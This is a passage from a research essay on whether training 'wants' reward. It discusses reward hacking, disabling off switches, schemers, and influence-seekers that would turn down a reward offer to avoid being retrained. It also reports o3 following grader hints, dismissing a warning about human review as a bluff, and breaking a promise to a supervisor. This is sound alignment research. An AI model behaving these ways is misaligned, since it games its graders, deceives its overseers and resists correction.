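A learner benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so the researchers tried giving that benefit to another learner. Their method, context swapping, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment, where each one faces the consequences of another learner's last move. Cooperating then raises a different learner's score, and copying the high-scoring learners no longer favours cooperation.

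Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to near the level seen in ordinary training and prevented every failure in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping again left the scoring formula unchanged.

Krueger and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a more realistic simulation, which modelled a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a user will click and puts an article at the top of the page. Users become more interested in whatever type appears there, and those who like it visit more often. The network can therefore become more accurate either by learning what its users like or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

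The users change even with ordinary training, because the researchers built these effects into the simulation. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. One might expect more accurate networks to change users more anyway, so the most useful comparison is between networks of equal accuracy. Networks from population-based training caused larger shifts than the others at accuracies above 60 per cent, but smaller shifts at low accuracies.

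Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these shifts, and it slowed learning when used without population-based training. The researchers think it is unsuitable here because the groups of users grow apart, so swapping moves a network that has learned to predict one group to another with different tastes. The results of the simple tests therefore carried over for population-based training but not for context swapping. The simulation is also crude, and the pattern held only if the mix of users began roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

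### When someone changes the action

The objective also leaves this open in settings other than prediction. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) asked what happens when the action taken differs from the one the model chose, for example because a supervisor intervenes. They compared four algorithms that pursue the same reward and usually have the same solution when nobody interferes.

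One of the four algorithms was Q-learning, which updates its estimates from the highest-valued next action. Two others were versions of Sarsa, a related algorithm that updates from the next action whether or not it has the highest value. When a supervisor can replace the model's action, it is ambiguous which action Sarsa should use. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the model's own choices, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that took place. The fourth was an evolution strategy, which tries out whole sets of parameters and moves towards those that earn the most reward.

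In one of their environments, a model first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. If the model is in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with an abort, which costs 3. The environment also reverses the model's first choice 10 per cent of the time. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result, and the average rewards follow from these rules:

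| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Tries to exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Tries to exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Tries to exploit | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Tries to exploit | 2.7 |

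A model that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. Only the evolution strategy did better, by producing a model that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw where doing so earns the most reward. Someone who reasoned that training wants reward would have correctly predicted only this one of the four results.

The difference comes from the update rules. When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, Q-learning records the loss of 3 as the value of aborting. It updates its estimate for exploiting only when an exploit goes through, which gives a reward of 3. Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake about the current action, but its estimate for choosing reality includes the losses from the aborts that followed, so it learns to choose the simulation.

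More training would not help Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt proved that it approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody interfered. Their proof assumes conditions like those of the standard convergence theorems, which don't cover estimates approximated by a network. Virtual Sarsa approaches the same behaviour under these conditions if it also comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

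The researchers also tested two of the 2017 gridworlds. In one, the model can disable its off switch to avoid interruptions. In the other, it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes its later moves unreliable. Models trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The two versions of Sarsa differ only in which next action enters the update. An engineer who knew only the reward could not have predicted whether training would produce a model that disables its off switch.

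### Other routes to self-influencing prediction

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might come to use its influence even if gradient descent on historical data does not train it to. The trained model might search for high-scoring predictions, or a process other than gradient descent might select between models, as in population-based training or economic competition. A model trained only on historical data might generalize unexpectedly once its predictions have effects. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient updates.

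Training takes the effects of predictions into account only in selection between models and in methods without gradients. In the other two cases, the updates might never have rewarded influence, and the behaviour would come from the trained model.

Hudson also ran a small simulation in which the gradient included the effect of a prediction. A model predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose between them based on its predictions. Hudson calculated the gradient through the user's choice, so an update could lower the loss by steering the user towards actions with more predictable outcomes. The model became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate over all eight actions combined, and the user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level.

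Hudson removed the user's choice from the gradient and continued training. This left the objective unchanged but excluded effects through the user's choice from the updates, and the model's influence declined. Training the model on a zero-sum contest between two of its own predictions, which did change the objective, reduced the influence faster and further.

### A narrower want

These results refute the any-means reading, but many of them fit a more careful attribution. We could say that training by gradient descent wants lower loss on data that it takes as given. This correctly predicts a currency forecast of 0, a bank-run forecast that depends on the starting point, and the pass in Krueger's supervised test. It also works for new cases, since anyone who knows how traders react to a forecast can work out where training will end without calculating any updates.

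In Dennett's terms, the attribution pairs the desire with a belief that the model's predictions do not affect the data. This belief is false in the currency example, but it is a fixed part of the update rule, like the assumption that the slope will continue. We can therefore describe it from the design stance.

The proofs by Langlois and Everitt support a similar attribution for Q-learning, which ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody altered its actions. Their diagrams show the causal structure that an algorithm optimizes, which they note may differ from the real one. However, they found no well-defined optimization problem that matches empirical Sarsa as a whole, and in some environments its equations have no solution. One could say that empirical Sarsa expects the supervisor to interfere later but never now, though this only restates the update rule as a belief.

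The words "on data that it takes as given" describe part of the training mechanism, namely which terms the gradient includes, and can't be derived from the formula for the loss. For REINFORCE in the currency example, the correct attribution would count the traders' reaction. For population-based training, it would have to count any effect of a learner's earlier behaviour on its current score. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine what training "wants", and an engineer has to know which effects feed into the update to choose the right attribution.

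She may not have to read the code to find out. She could run an unfamiliar algorithm on tests like those of Krueger and colleagues and see which incentives it reveals. From their tests, one could have predicted that population-based training would change the simulated news readers more, but not that context swapping would fail in that simulation. So the tests can suggest a narrower want, but she would still need to check it in the setting she cares about.

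She would also have to look at the whole procedure. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a recommender by gradient descent on recorded clicks, releases each to a separate group of users for a month, and continues training only the version that predicts its own users best. The gradient updates treat the clicks as fixed, but a version can be selected because it made its users more predictable.

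## From what training selects for to what the trained model wants

Even if training wants reward and training shapes the model, it doesn't follow that the model wants reward. A breeder who wants prizes doesn't get dogs that want prizes. To reach that conclusion, we would also have to assume that a process pursuing a goal produces things that pursue the same goal. This is false as a general rule, as the bottle cap showed, but it might still hold often enough in reinforcement learning to be useful.

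A well-known counterexample comes from the video game CoinRun, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) described an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it often ran past the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites this as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, because the agent remains skilful in new levels but uses its skill for something other than what the reward was for.

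Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave no reason to expect one over the other. Suppose instead that the coin is elsewhere in 2 per cent of levels and an agent running right always misses it there. Seeking the coin then earns 1 on average and running right earns 0.98. In the two-behaviour calculation used earlier for loopholes, coin-seeking with a starting probability of 0.01 would take about 2,700 units of time to reach even odds, compared with 90 when the difference in reward was 0.6. So even when training favours the intended goal, it may do so too weakly to affect what the model learns.

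### Turner's argument

The best-known criticism of the inference is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner called a model a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. He argued that reinforcement learning would not generally produce such models.

His main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having them. Now suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever made the robot recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because none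 of its earlier decisions were about the button.

Turner later corrected his claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He now says only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He also limited the essay's claims to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a model's behaviour directly without building a model of the environment to plan with.

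Turner objects to the argument that training must produce models that pursue reward because it selects models with high reward. By the same reasoning, natural selection, which favoured fitness, should have produced humans who try to maximize their number of descendants, and most humans don't. He also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always comes with it. If a model earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a model that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

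The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce a thing that pursues it. It doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs in neural networks. In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the comparison weak evidence. He wrote that human brains have much more going on than a search for behaviour that gets a high reward.

The standard convergence theorems don't show that a trained model wants what training selects for, because they assume that the learner keeps trying everything. Turner notes that a person who learned this way would inevitably become addicted to drugs if they were rewarding enough. But people can decide never to try drugs, and a capable model could likewise avoid experiences that would change what it pursues.

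### Objections to Turner

Christiano's main objection was that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world can work out which action will earn the most reward. Whenever that action differs from completing the task, this model scores higher than one that only tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour it. Steven Byrnes replied that a model might acquire the goal of completing the task early on, while reward and task completion still coincide, and then avoid situations that would change that goal. Christiano thought this would require the reward to match task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that human ratings nearly always differ slightly from task completion, so a model can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

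As with loopholes, how quickly training would produce such a model depends on both how much extra reward a model gets from thinking about the rater and how likely it is to think this way at the start. Christiano and Finnveden give good reasons to expect some extra reward, but Turner's argument is mostly about the starting probability.

The writer Gwern raised a different objection, arguing that an algorithm that doesn't plan can produce a model that does. A network might have to choose between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network trained by REINFORCE with no input learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it if the levers are swapped after training. Another network has a memory and is trained in the same way, but it sees the record of past rewards and the levers are sometimes swapped during training. After a swap, this network pulls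 the wrong lever a few times and then switches, although its parameters stay fixed.

We can work out when such a network should switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward nine times in ten, the bad one gives a reward once in ten, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has just swapped them. Each unrewarded pull of the previously good lever multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. After two failures in a row, the probability of a swap is 45 per cent, and after three it is 88 per cent. A network that switches after the third failure does what someone who wanted reward would do, and it learned this from an algorithm that contains no description of levers or swaps.

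Gwern concluded that how a training algorithm works doesn't settle whether the models it produces pursue reward. This counts against inferring that a model wants reward because "training wants reward" as much as it counts against Turner's argument. The example also can't show that the network values reward in Turner's sense, because pulling the levers involves no task that could be completed without reward.

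*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a model trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximize the reward function. It adds that the researchers who design these methods do aim to build a model that maximizes reward. This helps explain why their algorithms are good at raising reward, but a model doesn't automatically acquire its designers' goal.

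The same essay describes aliens who train a captive human to predict their language and operate on the person's brain after every wrong answer. If they carelessly leave the answers in view, the captive can score almost perfectly just to avoid surgery. The example shows that pursuing a high score need not mean valuing it for its own sake, even if, as one reader objected, a human starts with values and an untrained model does not.

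### Cheating and caring about reward

After language models began to exploit loopholes, people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" had covered two things since 2016. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as printing the expected answers. In the second, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner's essay concerned only the second, and he says nearly all observed cases are of the first kind.

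It can be hard to tell which kind a case belongs to. When o3 disabled the timer that measured its program's speed, it could be described as interfering with its reward or as just exploiting a faulty test. In a discussion of a similar case, one reader suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the case one of interfering with reward. We can't settle the question from what a model writes about its reasons, either. Turner lists four explanations for a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating how people write about AI, wanting reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

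The experiment closest to Turner's claim is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then tested whether it would edit the code for its own reward. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his prediction.

It is good evidence that the earlier training had not produced a model with a strong and general desire for a higher reward number. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if training then used the rewards from successful tampering to update the model. With the rewards in the earlier two-behaviour example, a behaviour that begins at this rate would take about 3,450 units of time to reach even odds, about four times as long as one that begins at one in a thousand. A developer who let such a run continue could not assume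 that the behaviour would stay rare.

Turner has withdrawn his argument that reward could become a model's main goal only if training reinforced thoughts about reward early on, before the model had learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He also suggests that a model trained on text describing clever AIs as reward seekers might come to act like them. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to emerge spontaneously.

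He has made two falsifiable predictions. The first is that no credible published result will show ordinary reinforcement learning producing a model that tries to influence the reward signal itself and, across varied tasks, chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. Models don't count if developers told them to maximize reward or trained them on examples of doing so. The second is that, even if such a model appears, nobody will show that reinforcement learning rather than imitation was responsible, for instance by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI.

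### How to calculate a motive's fitness

Even if selection for reward doesn't determine what a model wants, it might narrow down the possibilities. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model for this purpose. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that affects what the AI does, perhaps only in some situations. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. Training selects a pattern when the behaviour it causes leads to updates that increase the pattern's influence.

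Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that they predict will lead to a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and don't assume that the network has a separate part for each motivation. To find out which motivations training would select, they draw a causal graph. For a model that writes programs, a simple version runs as follows:

program → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → later effects on the world

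To calculate a motivation's fitness, we first work out what it would make the model do during training. We then trace how much that behavior increases the motivation's own influence in deployment, the period when people put the model to use.

In an invented example, the reward is the share of tests passed plus a reward model's score between 0 and 1. One test in ten is wrong, so a program can pass them all only by treating the wrong ones as special cases.

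| Aim | What the model hands in | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program | Correct program, plain explanation | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| Passing every test | Special-cased program, careless explanation | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Passing every test and impressing the reward model | Special-cased program, polished explanation | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Reward | Special-cased program, polished explanation | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
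| Power after deployment | Special-cased program, polished explanation | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The last three aims lead to the same program, so they earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call a combination of narrow aims, like the one in the third row, a kludge. The fourth row is a reward-seeker. The last is a schemer, which cares about something that comes after deployment and seeks reward only as a means to it. The developers' intended aim earns less than these three because the test and the reward model are faulty. If the developers fixed them, it might earn as much.

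Training can select for an aim even if achieving it is not a step toward gaining influence. For example, a pattern might aim for a high number in the log file that records the reward. As long as the model can raise that number only by writing a program that scores well, the pattern does as well as the reward-seeker. If the model finds a way to edit the log without changing the reward used in the updates, the pattern may lead it to neglect the program, and training will then select against the pattern. The pattern's fitness therefore depends on what the model is able to do.

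### Equal rewards, unequal results

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the calculation to Bayesian updating, with fitness as the evidence. An implicit prior covers everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others, including what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning and how simple a motivation is for a network to represent. They don't expect training to find the fittest behaviour, partly because a model may never try it.

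The update rule can also turn a small difference in starting points into a large one. Suppose the intended aim starts with a probability of 97 per cent, reward-seeking with 2 per cent and scheming with 1 per cent. Treat each aim as an option with its own parameter, give them the rewards in the table, and apply the softmax update from the loophole calculation in small steps. By the time the intended aim has fallen to 1 per cent, reward-seeking has risen to 97 per cent and scheming to only 2 per cent. Reward-seeking was twice as likely as scheming at the start and is now about fifty times as likely. The two aims always received the same reward, but the rule makes larger changes to options that are already common. Real motivations share parameters, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that two motivations with equal fitness on the causal graph can end training with different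 probabilities.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how the starting model matters. They trained several versions of the language model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a document with five rules that included avoiding harm and preferring certain cheeses. They then gave these versions and the original model the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased as mathematical problems. After 60 updates, the original model answered such requests harmfully 82 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent, while the constitution-trained versions did so 60 per cent of the time. After 120 updates, the two rates were about the same.

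The models still reasoned very differently before giving these answers. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models trained on a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks. All the models learned to cheat on these tasks, but those trained on a constitution cheated less on written tasks unlike the ones used in training. The reward predicted the models' behaviour in training well, but was less useful for predicting how they would justify it or what they would do elsewhere.

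### Reward is one target among several

Even a model that cares only about being selected might not care about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls a model a fitness-seeker if it wants influence in deployment or something that leads closely to it. One kind wants a high reward for the current episode, the stretch of activity that shares a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action. These two kinds behave identically in training if the only reward comes at the end of the episode. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to be the model in use and will give up reward for that.

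Developers could tell a pure reward-seeker from an influence-seeker by truthfully offering the model full control over its own reward in a closed environment. A reward-seeker would accept, even though this reveals what it wants, while an influence-seeker would decline because accepting could lead the developers to retrain or discard it. If the developers keep retraining models that accept, they may end up with an influence-seeker instead of a model that shares their aims.

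The details of the update can also favour one kind of pattern over another. Under the clipping rule that Shao and colleagues studied, a very high reward may change the model no more than a fairly high one. Redwood Research points out that a pattern that takes risks for very high rewards could therefore lose out to one that aims directly at being selected. Someone who infers the model's goal from the reward formula alone would miss this effect.

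*Fitness-Seekers* also gives a reason to expect reward-seekers more often than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to connect reward with its long-term aim, and if that reasoning never makes a difference in training, it may fade. Mallen and Shlegeris mention the counterargument that there are far more possible long-term aims, all of which lead to scheming, than ways of wanting reward. One reader replied that counting possible aims proves nothing unless we also know how likely a network is to learn each one.

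The descriptions of fitness-seekers are idealized, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed motives. Its later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, calls the misbehaviour of current models "somewhat incoherent" but says that it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. The essay describes its analysis as speculative. Mallen has also said that a capable AI's reflection on its own motives may be the most important influence on them, and that the behavioral selection model leaves this out. The behavioral selection model is also less useful if small accidents early in an AI's training affect everything that follows.

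The behavioral selection model keeps the useful part of "training wants reward", which is that behaviour with certain consequences becomes more common, without needing an agent to do the selecting. Developers may choose which model to release, but the reward and the update rule are only arrows on the graph. Mallen and Shlegeris take the intentional stance towards patterns in the trained model, much as biologists predicted the sex ratio correctly by treating the wasp, not selection, as the agent.

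### Tests of whether language models pursue reward

To find out whether a model pursues reward, researchers need cases where doing so conflicts with what people want. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model is told to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that the grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards even ones. A version of o3 from late in training returned 4.

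*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* studies this kind of conflict in more detail. A late version of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model did. It didn't follow the hint when the relevant field was called "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It also solved a variant in which the hint was written in an extremely obscure programming language. Even when the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, it sometimes followed the hint, often after deciding that the warning was a bluff.

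This comes close to choosing reward without task completion, but it doesn't meet Turner's conditions because it comes from a single toy environment and the model didn't try to change the reward signal. The author also doesn't conclude that o3 simply wanted reward, writing that "we can't tell what it is". One commenter argued that a schemer wouldn't reveal itself for so little. The author replied that a schemer might correctly judge that nobody would retrain it over a toy example.

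A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, so a hint in the prompt is a poor way to change what it believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of a model read that graders reward one style of programming and users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it read that graders reward, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the user.

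The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, the user or the developer's leadership. It mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during the capabilities run, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, o3's preference for the grader grew as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed little.

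The clearest result concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had read that the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it had read that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

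In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. A similar test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in an environment where they learned to cheat on programming tests. In one test of programming style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, so the increase suggests that the models learned something broader than a habit of editing test files. The strength of this tendency evidently varies between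 models.

These are the best reasons so far to think that reinforcement learning can make models pursue what they believe earns reward. In related work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded as reinforcement learning went on. But the upward trend comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Turner's definition requires the model to choose between following the grader and completing the task, but in the promise test, following a grader that rewarded task completion meant doing both.

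### Forecasting what the model will do

Everitt and colleagues defended the fiction that a trained model still pursues its training reward. This fiction is a reasonable basis for forecasts when new tasks resemble the training tasks, because behaviour that scored well in training will probably recur. An engineer can make such a forecast without deciding what the model wants. In CoinRun, she would have correctly predicted the model's behaviour on any new level with the coin on the right.

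She needs more than this to predict what the model will do when the aims that fitted its training lead to different actions. Suppose she has narrowed the possibilities in the invented programming example to a reward-seeker and a schemer. Both hand in the same program, so more high scores on such tasks would not change the odds between them. An honest test could change them. If she thinks a reward-seeker would accept the offer 90 per cent of the time and a schemer 20 per cent of the time, an acceptance multiplies the odds of a reward-seeker by 4.5. But if she agrees that a schemer might see little risk in accepting and puts its rate at 80 per cent, an acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

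## Whether the goals of training are literal or metaphorical

Most engineers who say that training wants a high score would probably add that they don't mean it literally. Dennett's account of belief and desire makes this harder to maintain than it looks, because it supports a short argument:

1. To have a goal is to behave in ways that people can reliably and widely predict from the intentional stance.
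2. People can reliably and widely predict training from the intentional stance.
3. So training has a goal.

Dennett's critics mostly dispute his definition of having a goal. In the passages of *True Believers* quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett says there is nothing more to being a believer than being "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". He accepted that this makes even a thermostat a modest kind of believer. But its beliefs are hardly about temperature, since the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices. The more ways a machine has of sensing and acting, the harder it is to reconnect it like this without changing how it works inside. Dennett saw "no magic moment" on this scale at which real belief begins.

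An optimizer resembles the thermostat's control mechanism. The same gradient descent reduces the errors of a model that reads particle detectors or one that predicts words, and it increases them if someone reverses the sign of the update. So even if Dennett's definition is right, the goal it attributes to training may be like the thermostat's.

### Following a rule and fitting one

The philosopher John Searle thought predictability was the wrong test. He said things that merely behave as though they have beliefs and desires have "as-if" intentionality, which he didn't count as intentionality at all. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, gives the example of a stone falling off a cliff. The formula ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, only describes how far the stone falls, even though one could say that the stone uses it to compute the distance.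 By contrast, when Searle drove in Britain, the rule "drive on the left" helped cause him to drive as he did.

Training differs from the stone because developers write the loss formula into the program and the computer derives every update from it. A different formula would usually produce different updates. The tendency of longer steps to end at flatter minima is more like the stone's fall, because nothing in the program refers to flatness. Barrett and Dherin's extra term only describes where the updates lead, unless somebody adds it to the loss. By Searle's distinction, "training wants lower loss" is closer to the literal truth than "training wants flat minima", even where both predict well.

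Searle lists eight marks of really following a rule, and training has something like two of them. One is that the rule helps cause the behaviour, and the other is that it does so under a particular description. In a British car, "drive on the left" and "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" lead to the same driving, but Searle followed only the rule about the left. Similarly, rewarding passed tests and rewarding solved problems would lead to the same updates if the tests were perfect, but only passed tests appear in the program. Training lacks the other marks. For example, it can't become conscious of its rule or choose whether to obey it. Searle found the same two marks in theories of unconscious computation in the brain, and he doubted they could occur without the rest.

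Searle would also question whether the loss formula causes anything as a formula. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that a physical state counts as a symbol only because someone treats it as one. The voltage in a chip is a physical fact, but it stands for a 1 only because people interpret it that way. Likewise, a number in the computer's memory is a loss only to the people who use it as one. This may be right about what the number means, but it makes no difference to forecasts, because the chip will go through the same states however people interpret them.

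Dennett replied to critics of this kind that there are no "real" intentional systems to contrast with the as-if ones. He argued that neither people nor machines respond to reasons perfectly, so they only approximate an ideal, better or worse, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one. Some engineers are so habit-bound that they adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, while others have brilliant insights into the reasons for and against it, and Dennett saw only differences of degree between them. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that having a goal requires unfailing competence, but it doesn't answer Searle, who thinks it requires at least the possibility of consciousness. No record of successful predictions could settle that disagreement.

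### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett kept Dennett's general approach but wanted to exclude thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he holds that we may attribute a goal only if doing so unifies cases that otherwise have nothing in common, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single link between stimulus and movement covers everything it does, so we need not say it wants food. Another animal finds food by various smells and sounds and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. Its movements have nothing in common except that each is likely to bring it food in the circumstances.

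Gradient descent is like the animal with the tentacles, because a single link, the update rule, covers everything it does. The results of training are more varied. They include a boat that circles in a lagoon and a language model that prints the expected answers to a test. An evolutionary algorithm, which works by a different mechanism, produced a program that deleted the answer file. We need the idea of a high score to say what these results have in common. But Bennett's condition concerns the varied behaviour of one animal, and these results come from separate processes that each followed a simple rule of their own.

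Dennett was not convinced that the condition draws a clear line. He wrote that what one theorist regards as a unifying concept, another will regard as "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning a list of automatic responses. Bennett agrees that unity is a matter of degree but adds that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Gradient descent on fixed data is at least close to the bottom of that scale.

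Bennett also asks why we should expect an animal that we have seen running and swimming after food to dig for it. Its past successes could be accidental, so the prediction needs further support. He suggests that the animal may have inherited many mechanisms that survived because they brought its ancestors food, or it may have learned from experience which movements bring food. He mentions that special creation could also support the prediction, but sets it aside. For training, creation is the actual explanation, since people who wanted lower loss built the process to lower it.

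### Design as the basis of prediction

The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats design as more basic than the intentional stance. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she imagines seeing a small part of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought someone had made it as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we assume that the creature was designed to act sensibly, in an animal's case by natural selection.

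Millikan uses "design stance" more broadly than it has been used so far. Someone who knows what a smoke alarm is for can predict that it will sound in smoke, without knowing how it works inside. "Training will lower the loss" can be the same kind of forecast, requiring only knowledge of what people built the process to do and that it usually works. If so, some forecasts that seem to support the intentional stance need only the design stance. Millikan thinks natural selection likewise has purposes but nothing resembling belief or inference. She also separates clever design from clever behaviour. A tortoise's shell is excellently designed, but the tortoise itself gets by with a few simple tricks, much as gradient descent applies one simple method to very different problems.

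However, it can be unclear what people designed a training process to do. They may have built it to increase the number of tests a model passes because they wanted the model to solve problems. If the model passes the tests by printing the expected answers instead of solving the problems, has training achieved its goal or made a mistake?

Dennett's example of a vending machine suggests that a training process that produces a cheating model has made a mistake. The machine accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is an error, but after the machine moves to Panama, accepting a quarter is the error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the difference has to come from what its owners want. The company that runs the training wants solved problems, so a cheating model is an error by the same standard.

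Bennett's method gives the opposite answer. He considers an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes catches fly-sized pieces of bark. It might mistake the bark for a fly, or it might simply want small dark things. Bennett would decide by looking at what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies but ignores every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies and mistook the bark for one. Training responds to passed tests even when the problem remains unsolved, so by Bennett's method it wants passed tests and has made no mistake. This is the attribution that correctly predicts loopholes.

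### Butlin on functions and goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) attributes goals to some trained systems but not to the process that trains them. He distinguishes having a goal from having a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because selection preserved hearts that did so, but it isn't an agent and has no goal. Training likewise preserves combinations of parameters that have the right effects, which gives those combinations functions.

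Butlin holds that a whole system can have a goal only if the learning that shaped it was sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system came to favour some outputs because they led to situations from which it could get more reward. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from the correct label for each image, and its answers had no effect on which image came next. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, could come to favour a move that earned nothing immediately but led to a position from which it could score highly. Butlin therefore counts DQN as an agent, but not AlexNet. DQN remains an agent after its developers freeze its parameters, because its moves still result from that learning.

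On this account, gradient descent has a function, which its designers gave it, but no goal, because its update rule wasn't learned. Language models trained only to predict the next word have no goals either, because, as Butlin points out, their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs.

Butlin's distinction is harder to apply when a language model gets one reward at the end of each response. He says that learners in bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If we treat a whole response as one choice, REINFORCE is solving a bandit problem, so the trained model gets no goal. If we treat each word as a choice, the model does get a goal, because every word changes the input for the next one and affects the final reward. The updates are identical either way, because a response's log probability is the sum of its words'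 log probabilities, and REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of that sum by the same reward. Butlin could reply that a language model produces one word at a time, but whether it has a goal would still depend partly on what we count as a single action.

### How wide and how reliable

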